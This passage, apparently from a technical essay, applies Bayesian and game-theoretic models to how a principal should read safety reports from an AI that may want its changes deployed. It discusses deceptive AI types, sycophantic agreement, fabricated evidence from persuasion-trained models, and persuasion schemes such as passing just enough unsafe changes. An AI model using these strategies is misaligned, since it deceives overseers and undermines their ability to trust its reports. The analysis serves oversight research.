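No honest type can do better than this, so doubt about honesty limits how much the principal can learn from a report of "safe", however expert the AI is. At h = 0.5 the ceiling is 2, which raises her probability to 0.75, short of the 0.8 she needs to deploy. If h is below 0.625, she would not deploy even if the AI were perfectly expert.

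| h | Ratio if the honest type is right 90% of the time | Probability of safety after "safe" | Probability if the honest type never errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 4.8 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 3.3 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

A more impressive report doesn't raise the ceiling if an AI that wants deployment could have written it too. Ten pages of analysis would settle the matter if they were genuine, but language models can produce ten pages for any conclusion. *Queer uses for probability theory* (2012), a textbook chapter, discusses the same problem with reports of extrasensory perception. If a reader starts out thinking deception more probable than telepathy, astonishing results mainly strengthen the case for deception. The ceiling rises only when an AI that wants deployment can't always produce the message, for example because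 the report includes a test that the principal can rerun.

Asking more copies of the AI doesn't help much either, because they probably share a motive. Suppose h = 0.8, all copies are of the same type, and honest copies make independent mistakes. Two "safe" reports then have a ratio of 4.1, compared with 10.8 if each copy's honesty were independent of the others'. Ten "safe" reports have a ratio of only 2.4, lower than for a single report. Ten honest copies would all call a safe change "safe" only 35% of the time, so unanimity is a reason to suspect a motive.

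### Updating on safety and honesty together

A report is evidence about both the AI and the change. To update on both, the principal assigns a probability to each combination of hypotheses about them, multiplies it by the probability of the report under that combination, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With h = 0.8, she gets the following.

| Combination | Before the report | After "safe" | After "unsafe" |
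|---|---|---|---|
| Safe change, honest AI | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Safe change, AI that wants deployment | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Unsafe change, honest AI | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Unsafe change, AI that wants deployment | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0 |

After "safe", the probability that the change is safe rises from 0.6 to 0.83, while the probability that the AI is honest falls from 0.8 to 0.70. It falls because an AI that wants deployment says "safe" more often than an honest one does. The two questions are also now linked. If a test then shows that the change is unsafe, her probability that the AI is honest drops to 0.29. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, study this two-way influence in people's judgments of testimony. (What the principal can learn about h from a long series of outcomes is a later subject.)

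The report "unsafe" is fully credible here, since only an honest AI would make it. For any h above zero, it lowers the probability of safety to 0.14, just as it would if she had no doubts about the AI. *A Reputation Game Simulation* (2021), which models agents who may lie about themselves and each other, includes a similar rule. When a speaker describes itself as much worse than the listener believed, the listener can take the statement as honest.

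This depends on the principal knowing which way the AI would lean. Suppose she keeps h at 0.8 but divides the remaining 0.2 equally between an AI that always says "safe" and one that always says "unsafe", perhaps because its training penalized it heavily for passing bad changes. Her total doubt about the AI is the same, but she now discounts "safe" less and "unsafe" more. "Safe" raises the probability of safety to 0.87 instead of 0.83, while "unsafe" lowers it only to 0.25.

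### The cost of a wrong model

Following the honest type gains the principal 0.38 per change, and following the dishonest type loses her 1. If the AI is honest with probability h, a principal who deploys whenever she reads "safe" expects 0.38h − (1 − h), or 1.38h − 1. At h = 0.8 this is 0.10, so a one-in-five chance of dishonesty removes nearly three quarters of the value of the advice. At h = 0.5 it is −0.31. A principal who treats such an AI as honest expects to gain 0.38 per change but loses 0.31 on average, when she could have had 0 by ignoring it.

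With the correct model, free advice can't lower her expected payoff. After each report she picks the action that is best given that report. One of her options is whatever she would have done without advice, so by her own estimate she does at least as well as that after every report, and therefore on average. At h = 0.5, with the correct model, she does not deploy after "safe" and gets 0.

Whether an AI with h = 0.5 is useful depends on the decision. Suppose a failed change has a payoff of −1 instead of −4, because the company can easily undo it. Without advice, the principal would now deploy, for an average payoff of 0.2. If she consults the AI and holds back the changes it calls unsafe, she gets 0.5 when it is honest and 0.2 when it isn't, or 0.35 on average. An AI suspected of wanting deployment can therefore usefully warn a principal who would otherwise deploy, even though it can't persuade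 a reluctant one to.

Levinstein, Salow and colleagues (2021) propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision using the expert's opinions rather than one's own. By that standard the principal shouldn't defer to this AI, because she would do worse by following it on the higher-stakes decision, though she should still read its reports.

### Distortions that can be undone

An AI that wants deployment can distort its reports without always saying the same thing. For example, if the principal asks it to predict a change's downtime, it might always subtract 10 minutes from its honest estimate. If she knows this rule, she can add the 10 minutes back and recover the estimate. A distortion is invertible in this way if each honest report turns into a different distorted one. An AI that calls both safe and unsafe changes "safe" pools them under one message, so nobody can tell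 them apart from the message, even with perfect knowledge of the rule.

To work back from the AI's report to its honest estimate, the principal must know the size of the distortion. Suppose the honest estimate has a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and the principal's uncertainty about how much the AI subtracts has a standard deviation of 12. The corrected estimate then has a standard deviation of 13. Exaggeration can also cause pooling at the end of a scale. If an AI adds 10 points to a safety score that stops at 100, every change that deserved 90 or more gets 100.

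In one simple setting, language models mostly distorted their reports in a way the receiver could undo. *Truthful AI Advisors* reports a test in which eight models each saw a number between 0 and 1 and sent a message about it. Under their instructions, their payoff was highest if the receiver's estimate equaled the number plus a fixed bias. Game theory predicts that biased senders will pool the numbers into a few intervals (the next section explains why). The models instead tended to announce the number plus the bias. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the number, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing. At the largest bias, 0.12, the messages contained about 4.5 times as much information as the theory allows in equilibrium.

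This result is encouraging for a principal who knows her AI's bias, but she has to read the reports in a way that recovers the values of the numbers in them. The same messages looked almost uninformative when the researchers used software that compared them only as text. The models may also not always reveal as much. The reasoning models pooled only when prompted. When the prompt stated how many intervals the equilibrium had, they named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages.

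### The yes-man

The AI's report may depend on what the principal already believes, as well as on the truth and the AI's motive. In a survey, Valsecchi credits the decision analyst Simon French with the example of "the ultimate yes-man", who repeats the decision maker's opinion to her. If she treats the repetition as independent evidence, she will revise her belief even though she has only heard her own opinion.

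For example, the principal tells an AI that she thinks a change has a 0.6 probability of being safe, and the AI agrees. She multiplies her odds of 1.5 by the AI's odds of 1.5, which raises her probability to 0.69. She tells the AI her new opinion, it agrees again, and she reaches 0.84 and deploys the change. Because the AI was only repeating her opinion, the correct likelihood ratio was 1 both times. Checking the AI's calibration wouldn't have exposed the repetition, because an AI that repeats the opinions of a well-calibrated principal is well calibrated itself. French argued in *Calibration and the Expert Problem* (1986) that calibration can't usefully be defined independently of the decision maker.

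A subtler yes-man supplies evidence for the principal's opinion instead of repeating it. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, work out how this affects a Bayesian who believes the evidence is impartial. To apply their argument to the software change, suppose the principal names a verdict in proportion to her beliefs, so she says "safe" 60% of the time. The AI replies as an honest AI would if her verdict were true, so it agrees with her 90% of the time. She therefore reads "safe" in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of cases and raises her probability that the change is safe to 0.93. In the other 42% she lowers it to 0.14. Her average probability is still 0.6, because she receives each reply exactly as often as she expected. She has become much more confident in one direction or the other without learning anything. If she acts on this confidence,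 she deploys 58% of changes regardless of whether they are safe, and loses 0.58 per change.

In simulations, knowing that the AI may be sycophantic helps users but does not fully protect them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates 100-round conversations about a claim to which the user initially gives even odds. In each round the user states an opinion and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. With probability π, the chatbot chooses or invents whatever evidence best supports that opinion. Otherwise, it passes on a true piece of evidence at random. A naive user assumes that π is zero. When π was 1, half of the naive users became at least 99% confident of something false. An informed user treats π as unknown and updates beliefs about π and the claim together, much as in the table above. Informed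 users went wrong far less often, but for π between 0.1 and 0.5 they still did so more often than users of an impartial chatbot. At higher values of π, the sycophancy was easier to detect.

This is consistent with the claim that free advice can't hurt a principal with the correct model, because that claim is about averages. If an informed user starts from even odds, the laws of probability imply that she will reach 99% confidence in something false in at most about one conversation in a hundred, averaged over the values of π she considered possible. For particular values of π, it can happen more often than with an impartial chatbot.

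Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that could only choose among true facts. This restriction gave naive users some protection. But the restricted chatbot was more effective against informed users than the one that invented evidence, probably because selection is harder to detect than invention. So a principal who verifies every statement in an AI's report still needs a model of how the AI chose what to include.

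### Allowing for what the AI knows about the principal's view

To handle a yes-man, the principal has to make the likelihood depend on what she told the AI. In the earlier example, flattery toward a developer who hoped to hear "safe" multiplied the odds of that answer by six and cut its likelihood ratio to about 2.5. If the developer had instead hinted at expecting "unsafe", and flattery had divided the odds of "safe" by six, the AI would pass 60% of safe changes and about 2% of unsafe ones, giving "safe" a ratio of 33. An answer from such an AI is therefore much stronger evidence when it disagrees with the principal than when it agrees.

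In this example, the principal gets no value from the advice if the AI thinks she hopes for "safe", because she can't act on the answer. She gets 0.33 per change if it thinks she expects "unsafe" and 0.38 if it doesn't know her view, so she would do best to keep her view to herself.

Some intuitive rules for judging messages don't account for this. In *A Reputation Game Simulation*, "critical" agents trust a message less the more it surprises them, so they tend to trust a yes-man who tells them what they already believe. "Smart" agents instead compare two explanations. They consider a message probably honest if it fits the speaker's real opinion, and probably a lie if it fits better with the speaker's guess at what the listener believes, plus a small distortion. This is close to what a supra-Bayesian would do, though she would weigh the explanations by their probabilities.

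She also needs to know how strongly her AI responds to her opinion. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, measured this for several mostly small language models, on questions such as how a conversation would end or whether an action was morally acceptable. They asked for each probability with no opinion stated, with a named third person's opinion, and with the user's opinion. The third person's opinion serves as a control, because an opinion can be evidence that a model may be right to respond to. They define sycophancy as the additional shift when the opinion is the user's.

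Stating the user's opinion moved the log-odds toward that opinion by an average of 0.15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.40 for GPT-4o mini and 1.16 for the smallest Llama model, compared with stating no opinion. Most of GPT-4o mini's shift also appeared when the opinion was a third person's, so only 0.08 counted as sycophancy. For the Llama model, all of it did. This control is imperfect because mentioning only one third person's opinion may hint that the user shares it, which would make sycophancy look smaller than it is. But a user may know more about the question than a stranger does, in which case some of the additional shift is reasonable.

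In her own update, the principal should subtract the whole shift, however much of it is reasonable, because all of it reflects her own opinion, which she has already counted. If these averages applied to her question, she should read a probability of 0.8 from GPT-4o mini as 0.73, and the same number from the Llama model as 0.56. She can undo the shift because a constant shift in log-odds is invertible. If she asks for a one-word verdict, the same pressure leads the advisor to give safe and unsafe changes the same verdict, which is a reason to ask for probabilities.

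Atwell and colleagues also trained the Llama model to give probabilities consistent with its own stated beliefs. One version of the training cut the additional shift for the user's opinion from 1.16 to 0.12, which removed most of the sycophancy by the researchers' measure. But the response to a third person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, so the total response to the user's opinion fell only to 0.78, leaving two thirds of the echo that the principal has to subtract.

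### Why a fixed model can be exploited

All these corrections assume that the AI's reporting rule stays the same when the principal starts to correct for it. A strategic advisor would change the rule. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri derive the best report against a decision maker who never revises her model of the advisor. Her prior estimate is μ, and she gives the recommendation S a weight of w relative to her prior, so she decides on (μ + wS)/(1 + w). An advisor that wants the decision to be r sets this equal to r and solves for S:

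S = r + (r − μ)/w

If the decision maker's prior estimate is 0, she gives it and the advice equal weight (w = 1), and the advisor wants her to settle on 10, the advisor recommends 20 and she settles on 10. She calculates that her variance has halved, although the advisor would have recommended 20 whatever the truth was.

The same formula is harmless if the advisor's target is the truth. When the true number is 10, the advisor again recommends 20, and the decision maker arrives at 10. If the advisor had recommended 10, she would have ended up at 5. So she can't tell from the size of an exaggeration whether it hurts her, and has to know what the advisor's target depends on.

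Now suppose the advisor's target is always the truth plus 4, and she knows it. If the truth is 6, the advisor recommends 20 and she would settle on 10, so she decides to subtract 4 from her usual answer. An advisor that anticipates this recommends 28, and she ends up at 10 again. If she subtracts 8, it recommends 36, so a fixed correction fails just as discounting the advice did. The language models in *Truthful AI Advisors* added their bias only once, so a receiver could undo it by subtraction. Their reports were therefore useful, but the models could have played the game better.

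A second opinion doesn't solve the problem if the advisor can predict it. Suppose the decision maker also consults a personal AI that says 4, and she gives it the same weight as her prior and the advisor. If the advisor knows she will do this, it recommends 26, so that the average of 0, 26 and 4 is its target of 10. If there is an even chance that she will consult the personal AI, the advisor compromises by recommending 21.8, and she settles on 10.9 without the second opinion or 8.6 with it. Liu and Sinchaisri find that the advisor misses its target by the most at intermediate probabilities of consultation, and not at all when she always or never consults. Unpredictability weakens the advisor's control, but in this example her decision still follows the advisor's target rather than the truth.

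The principal can also choose her response to influence what the advisor reports. *Shannon meets Myerson* (2020) gives an example with three possible facts, 0, 1 and 2. If the receiver takes messages at face value, the sender reports 0 as 1, and she can be sure of recovering only one of the three. If she deliberately reads every "1" as 2 instead, the sender no longer gets what it wanted by reporting 0 as 1, so the other messages become more informative and she recovers more than one fact. In general, though, even the best response may recover only part of what the sender knows.

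The principal's model of the AI therefore depends on how she responds to its reports, and her best response depends on her model. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony indoors if the forecast probability of rain is high enough. A relative of the forecaster owns the banquet hall, and any forecast above the mayor's threshold benefits the family equally. If the mayor knows about the relationship and adjusts for it, the two are playing a game, and one has to look for its equilibria. Boutilier notes that these equilibria would generally leave the decision maker uncertain about what the expert believes.

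In the software example, the mixture model passes this test when h is above 0.72. The principal deploys after "safe", so an AI that wants deployment can do no better than to say "safe" every time, as the model assumes. At h = 0.5, she ignores "safe" and the AI gets no deployments. It would do better if it said "safe" for every safe change but only 60% of unsafe ones, because "safe" would then be just strong enough evidence for her to deploy. But she knows that once she deployed on "safe", the AI would gain by saying it for the other 40% as well.

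## Advice without commitment: cheap talk

The AI at the end of the last section isn't bound to a particular way of reporting. It chooses its message after it learns the facts, nobody can verify the message, and the message has no direct effect on payoffs. Game theorists call this kind of communication cheap talk.

### An AI that always wants deployment

Suppose the principal knows that the AI gains from every deployment, whether or not the change is safe. If one report made her more likely to deploy than another, the AI would never send the other. So all the reports it does send must lead to deployment equally often. Her updated probabilities must average to her prior of 0.6, so they can't all reach the 0.8 she needs to deploy. At least one report therefore leaves her unwilling to deploy, and because all reports lead to deployment equally often, the rest must too. She decides as she would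 have without the AI. Its reports might still contain evidence about the change, but too little to alter her decision.

An AI whose objective also penalizes failures can give more useful advice. Suppose its review gives a probability of safety uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 1, with a mean of 0.6. The principal's threshold for deployment is 0.8, and the AI's is 0.7. If the AI recommends every change that meets its own threshold, the recommended changes are safe 85% of the time on average, so the principal follows the recommendations. She gains about 0.09 per change, three quarters of the 0.125 she would gain if she knew the AI's probability. She follows the recommendations only if the AI's threshold is at least 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, for example, the recommended changes would be safe only 75% of the time, so she would ignore the AI.

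### Interests that differ by a fixed amount

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what an advisor can convey when the decision is a number instead of a yes or no. Suppose the principal has decided to release a change gradually and must pick the share of customers who get it in the first week. The right share is s, which only the AI knows. Before the report, she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally probable. If she picks a, the payoffs are

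principal: −(a − s)²

AI: −(a − s − b)²

The AI therefore wants a share larger than the right one by its bias, b, which the principal knows. After any report, her best choice is the average of the values of s she still considers possible.

Exact reports can't be an equilibrium because the AI would exaggerate them and, as in the last section, offset any fixed correction. But a vague report can be credible, because the AI can exaggerate it only by reporting the next interval up, which may move the decision-maker further than the AI wants.

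Suppose the AI reports only which of several intervals, or cells, contains s. The principal picks the midpoint of the cell. If a boundary between two cells lies at t, an AI that finds s exactly at t must be indifferent between the two reports, since otherwise it would also send the better one for values just across the boundary. It wants t + b, so t + b must lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the neighboring boundaries are at r below and u above, this means

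t + b = ½ × [(r + t)/2 + (t + u)/2]

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

u − t = (t − r) + 4b

Each cell is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. The AI's low reports are fairly precise and its high reports are vague, because it always has an incentive to overstate.

The cell lengths have to add up to 1. If there are N cells and the first has length L, the total is NL + 2bN(N − 1), so L is positive only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The largest N that satisfies this is the smallest whole number that is at least

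−½ + ½√(1 + 2/b)

For b = 0.04, the expression is about 3.07, so there can be four cells, with lengths 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49. At the boundary of 0.18, the AI wants 0.22 and is indifferent between the shares for the two adjacent cells, 0.095 and 0.345, because both are 0.125 away. For b = 0.12, there are only two cells, and the principal picks 0.13 or 0.63.

| Bias b | Cells | Boundaries | Shares the principal picks | Reduction in her expected squared error |
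|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.01, 0.05, 0.14, 0.26, 0.42, 0.63, 0.87 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.005, 0.095, 0.345, 0.755 | 84% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.67 | 68% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.13, 0.63 | 58% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.5 | 0% |

Two cells require 4b to be less than 1, so the AI can convey nothing once b reaches 0.25. Suppose it tried to separate only the very lowest values from the rest. The principal would pick about 0 after the low report and about 0.5 after the other. With a bias above 0.25, the AI would prefer 0.5 even if the right share were 0, so it would never send the low report. Communication fails even though the AI still cares about the right share and would accept a smaller release for a worse change.

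Crawford and Sobel proved for a broad class of payoffs that every equilibrium divides the scale into cells in this way. Under some further assumptions, both sides expect, before the AI learns s, to do best in the equilibrium with the most cells, and the principal expects to do better in it the closer their interests are. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof that these equilibria exist and repaired it.

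The AI doesn't profit from its bias in any of these equilibria. The shares the principal picks average 0.5, exactly as they would if she knew s, so on average the AI never gets the larger releases it wants. Its expected loss equals hers plus b². At b = 0.04 that is 0.0148, compared with 0.0016 if it could somehow be held to honest reports. Both sides lose from the AI's freedom to say anything. (Whether a deployed model has this freedom is a question for the next section.)

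### Babbling and the choice of a likelihood

Babbling, in which reports carry no information, is an equilibrium whatever the bias b, even when b is 0 and the listener and the AI want exactly the same thing. Valsecchi writes in her survey that the listener's expectation of noise is always self-fulfilling. If the listener ignores the AI, it loses nothing by reporting at random, and if it reports at random, she is right to ignore it.

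A supra-Bayesian can't derive the likelihood of each report from only what the AI knows and what it wants. At b = 0.04 there are equilibria with one, two, three and four cells, all consistent with the same knowledge and motive. When she receives the highest report, she should pick 0.755 if there are four cells, 0.71 if there are two and 0.5 if the AI is babbling. The theory also doesn't fix which words go with which cell, since exchanging the messages produces another equilibrium, but in practice the ordinary meaning of words probably settles this.

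The principal also needs evidence of how the AI reports. Past cases with known answers provide some, but they show how it reported when it expected a particular response from her. If she had been ignoring its reports, a run of useless ones wouldn't prove that it has no useful information. A likelihood ratio of 1 can correctly describe those reports and still result partly from her ignoring them.

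### Reports that cost something to falsify

Cheap talk assumes that the AI incurs no penalty for a false report. That may be wrong for an AI whose training penalized false statements, or one whose claims an auditor sometimes checks. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds such a penalty to the model. In his main example, an AI that claims the right share is r when it is s incurs a penalty of k(r − s)², where k sets how severe the penalty is.

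The AI then exaggerates, and the principal can mostly see through it. Below some cutoff, each value of s leads to a different claim, so she can work backwards from the claim to the value. The size of the exaggeration follows from weighing its benefit against its cost. When she has worked out s correctly, raising her choice by a small amount e is worth 2be to the AI. To achieve this, it has to raise its claim by e times the slope of r, at a cost of 2k(r − s)e times that slope. Setting the two equal gives

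slope of r = b / [k(r − s)]

The exaggeration is zero at s = 0, grows quickly, and levels off toward b/k if the scale is long enough. Claims can't go above 1, so the AI eventually has no room left to exaggerate further and makes the same claim for all the highest values.

With b = 0.12 and k = 0.25, for example, an AI that finds s = 0.3 claims 0.66, and the principal correctly infers that s = 0.3. If s is above about 0.56, the AI claims 1 and she picks 0.78. The advice reduces her expected squared error by 92%, compared with 58% under cheap talk. Lying costs also allow some communication where cheap talk allows none. In this example, reports become uninformative only when b is at least k + 0.25, or 0.5 here, so an AI with a bias of 0.4 could still convey something.

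The AI gains nothing from exaggerating but can't safely stop. If it truthfully claimed 0.3, the principal would conclude that the right share was 0.08. Applying the same correction to an honest AI would make her estimate badly wrong, so she still needs the mixture of types from the last section, with a probability for each.

Several things can act as a lying cost. Kartik shows that a chance q that the listener is credulous works like a cost with k = q/(1 − q), because an exaggerated claim would lead a credulous listener to go further than the AI wants. A one-in-five chance is equivalent to k = 0.25. The cost is then lowest when the AI claims s + b instead of s, since that is what it would tell a listener it expected to believe it fully.

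He also considers an AI that can be vague or silent without penalty. If it always prefers a higher number, the principal can assume the lowest value that a vague statement allows. If the AI says the right share is "somewhere between 0.2 and 0.9", she picks what she would have picked after a claim of 0.2. The AI then gains nothing from being vague. This offers some protection against the omissions that Wu and colleagues found in flight recommendations, if the principal notices that something is missing.

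Lying costs also affect whether the principal should ask the AI for advice or let it decide. Kartik cites a result by Wouter Dessein that, with the payoffs used here, letting the AI decide is better for her than cheap talk whenever cheap talk could be informative. At b = 0.12, the AI's choice would always be too high by 0.12, for a squared error of 0.0144, compared with 0.0352 in the two-cell equilibrium. With a lying cost of k = 0.25, her squared error from asking for advice falls to about 0.007, so she should keep the decision. Dessein's result does not justify handing decisions to an AI of unknown bias, and the AI that always wants deployment would deploy everything.

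### When the AI interprets data that both can see

Often the principal can see the evidence herself but needs help interpreting it. Suppose 3 of 20 automated tests failed on a change. The failures could come from an unreliable test machine, a real fault, or both. Each interpretation is a likelihood function, because it specifies how probable such a test record is for a better or worse change. A supra-Bayesian normally supplies this function herself. If she takes it from the AI, the AI's motive affects her update through the likelihood function, where she may not think to look for it.

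Bauch and Foerster (2025), in *Strategic communication of narratives*, model the communication of interpretations as a cheap-talk game. The sender and receiver see the same data, but only the sender knows which of a finite set of interpretations is true. The receiver understands the sender's motive. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only a range containing the true interpretation, where interpretations are ordered by the action the receiver would take if she knew each to be true. For each number from one up to some maximum, there is an equilibrium in which the sender's messages lead to that many distinct actions.

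Suppose the right share of customers is 0.8 if the test machine is unreliable, 0.5 in the mixed case and 0.1 if the fault is real. An AI with a bias of 0.12 can credibly report any of the three, because in the mixed case it wants 0.62, which is closer to 0.5 than to 0.8. With a bias of 0.2 it wants 0.7 in the mixed case, so it would report that the machine is unreliable. If the three interpretations are equally probable, it can then credibly report only "a real fault" or "not just a real fault", and the principal picks 0.65 after the second report. A moderately biased AI can therefore give full information when the possible interpretations lie far enough apart, but never when the right share varies continuously.

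The paper compares its receiver with a naive one from earlier work, who adopts any interpretation that fits the data better than the one she started with. The sender does better against the naive receiver whichever interpretation is true. A good fit is weak evidence when the AI could have chosen the interpretation for its fit. The receiver sometimes benefits from naivety too, because suspicion can block a report that would have helped both her and the sender.

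### What language models do when told they are biased

*Truthful AI Advisors*, which found that language models add their bias to the true number, is built around these equilibria. It used 39,569 model calls in total. In the main runs, each of eight models received the same 200 numbers at five levels of bias (0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12) and under three prompt wordings. Four were ordinary chat models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B) and four were reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3).

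To measure how informative the messages were, the researchers divided the scale into 20 equal bins and calculated how much a message reduced uncertainty about which bin the number was in. The measure is 0 for babbling and 1 for full revelation.

| Bias b | Most informative equilibrium | The four chat models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
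| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

The messages became less informative as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but at every positive bias they revealed far more than equilibrium messages would. Human senders in laboratory experiments on cheap talk also often reveal more than they would in equilibrium.

A sender facing a receiver who believes everything would report exactly s + b. The models may have been optimizing against such a receiver, or they may have been honest by habit and adjusted slightly for the stated payoff. Changing the prompt's wording did little to distinguish these explanations. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff, rather than telling them that honesty was important, changed the information measure by at most 0.04, and the direction of the change depended on how the researchers decoded the messages. Llama may just have been repeating the number in its prompt, since it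 correctly identified what the sender and the receiver each wanted only once in 15 tries, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time.

The reasoning models named correct cells only after a hint about how many there were. With the hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 84–99% of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65–80%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 27–64% and Kimi-K3 in 20–45%. The four chat models never named correct cells, even with the hint. So the reasoning models had at least some of the ability to calculate the cells, but did not use it unprompted.

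As a control, the researchers also gave the models a number of cells that was too high by two. Three of the reasoning models then named a true equilibrium cell in at most 2% of their messages, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 9–35%. This suggests that the models mostly built their cells around whatever number they were given rather than working out the equilibrium. At a bias of 0.01, the hint also made the reasoning models worse off, because it moved them from almost full revelation to something close to the equilibrium.

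The study nearly reached the opposite conclusion because its original decoder (the program that played the receiver) compared messages only as text and lost the values of the numbers in them. Averaged over the positive biases, this decoder gave an information measure of 0.30, close to the equilibrium value of 0.32, so the models would have seemed to follow the theory almost perfectly. The researchers caught the error through a planned check at zero bias, where the decoder should have recovered nearly all the variation in the true numbers but recovered only 53%. A decoder that read the numbers recovered 99% and gave an average information measure of 0.86 over the positive biases.

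The program that counted cells had a second error. It penalized each additional cell so heavily that it could never return more than two, whatever the data. A principal who uses software to estimate an AI's error process could make either mistake, and the easiest protection is to run the software first on reports whose information content she already knows.

### Models trained on a conflict of interest

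The benchmark created the conflict of interest with a sentence in the prompt, so its results show how models respond to a description of a motive. They are decent evidence of how a model behaves when an operator adds a sales target to its instructions, but much weaker evidence about a model whose training rewarded it for changing people's minds.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, ran that kind of training on two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The model acted as prosecutor in trials from the records of London's Old Bailey court, with a fixed list of evidence. A larger model acted as juror and stated its probability of conviction after each of three rounds. The reward was almost entirely the increase in that probability. Over 100 training steps, the smaller model's average increase rose from 0.49 to 0.86 against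 a juror who started at 0.1. Over the same training, the models' fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also fabricated more when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, which they had not been trained to do.

These models didn't add a constant that the juror could subtract. Training found the best policy against a fixed and rather credulous juror, which isn't an equilibrium because the juror never adapted. A juror with the right prior and a correct model of the prosecutor couldn't become more convinced on average, let alone by 0.86. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) found that models trained to sell to simulated customers also became better at selling to humans, so tricks learned on a simulated listener may work on real people too.

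Penalizing misaligned tactics in the reward helped, and it amounts to building a lying cost into the training. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining the penalty with guidance on acceptable strategies and a few clean examples. Part of the problem was that the models often failed to identify their own fabrications as false, and they got worse at this as training went on. A penalty that deters only statements the AI can identify as false would miss those fabrications.

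### Advisors that learn from the principal's decisions

Neither study lets both sides adjust. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) pairs a learning advisor with a principal who responds correctly at every step of Crawford and Sobel's game. The advisor uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. For each possible value of s, it keeps a running estimate of the payoff from each message. It usually sends the message with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. It has no information about the principal's motives or game theory.

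Babbling is an equilibrium even when the advisor and the principal want the same thing, but an advisor that starts out babbling then learns to be informative. Suppose it happens to send one message slightly more often when s is 0.2. The principal then moves her response to that message slightly toward 0.2. This raises the payoff from sending the message at 0.2, so the advisor sends it more often there, and the message becomes more informative. At values of s far from 0.2, sending the message now gives a lower payoff, so the advisor stops sending it there.

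Any policy on which the learning settles is provably close to an equilibrium and achieves most of what full revelation would. With 21 possible values of s, such a policy achieves at least 98% of the gain over no advice. In 1,000 simulations that started from babbling, this share ranged from 98% to 99.5%.

The advisor usually stops short of full revelation because it experiments. The principal knows that any message might be a random trial, so she responds to an extreme report with an action a little closer to the middle. The advisor learns to correct for this by exaggerating, so the most extreme values end up sharing messages. When the experimentation declined very slowly, the advisor nearly always reached full revelation.

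When the advisor's bias exceeds a small threshold (0.025 with 21 values of s), the learning never settles. The paper proves that it could settle only near an equilibrium, and that none of the equilibria is stable. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the highest values of s permanently share one or more messages. Below them, the advisor reveals s almost exactly, but the meanings of the messages keep changing. For each value, the advisor learns to send the message that used to mean a slightly higher one. The principal adjusts her interpretation, and the advisor switches to a higher message again. Eventually the message for the lowest value is sent only in random trials, so the principal starts to read it as meaning a middling value. The advisor then learns that this message works well for middling values, and the cycle continues.

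On average, these cycles left both sides better off than the best Crawford–Sobel equilibrium. The advisor always tries to exaggerate but never gets more than a step ahead of the principal's interpretation, so each message stays close to a single value. Reducing experimentation very slowly helped when interests were aligned, but it lowered the biased advisor's own payoff.

The result depends heavily on how quickly the principal learns. In the main model she knows the advisor's current policy at every moment, but the authors show that it is enough for her to learn faster than the advisor does. They conjecture that if she learned more slowly, the reports would become more extreme and might collapse into babbling. Customers who estimated an AI's error rates a year ago are in this second situation if the company retrains the AI every month on which reports customers accepted. Their estimates may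 have been accurate at the time, but the reports could have become more extreme over several rounds of retraining since then.

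## Advice from a policy fixed in advance: Bayesian persuasion

Under cheap talk, an AI that always wants deployment never gets it, because the principal ignores its reports. The AI would do better if it could commit in advance to a rule, known to the principal, for what it says in each case. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out which rule such an advisor would choose.

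### Passing just enough unsafe changes

Suppose the AI can tell safe changes from unsafe ones without error. It commits to saying "safe" for every safe change and for a random 37.5% of unsafe ones. Out of 100 changes, 60 are safe, and the AI says "safe" for all of them and for 15 of the 40 unsafe ones. The principal therefore reads "safe" 75 times, and the report is true 60 of those times. When she reads "safe", her probability that the change is safe is exactly 0.8, which is just high enough for her to deploy.

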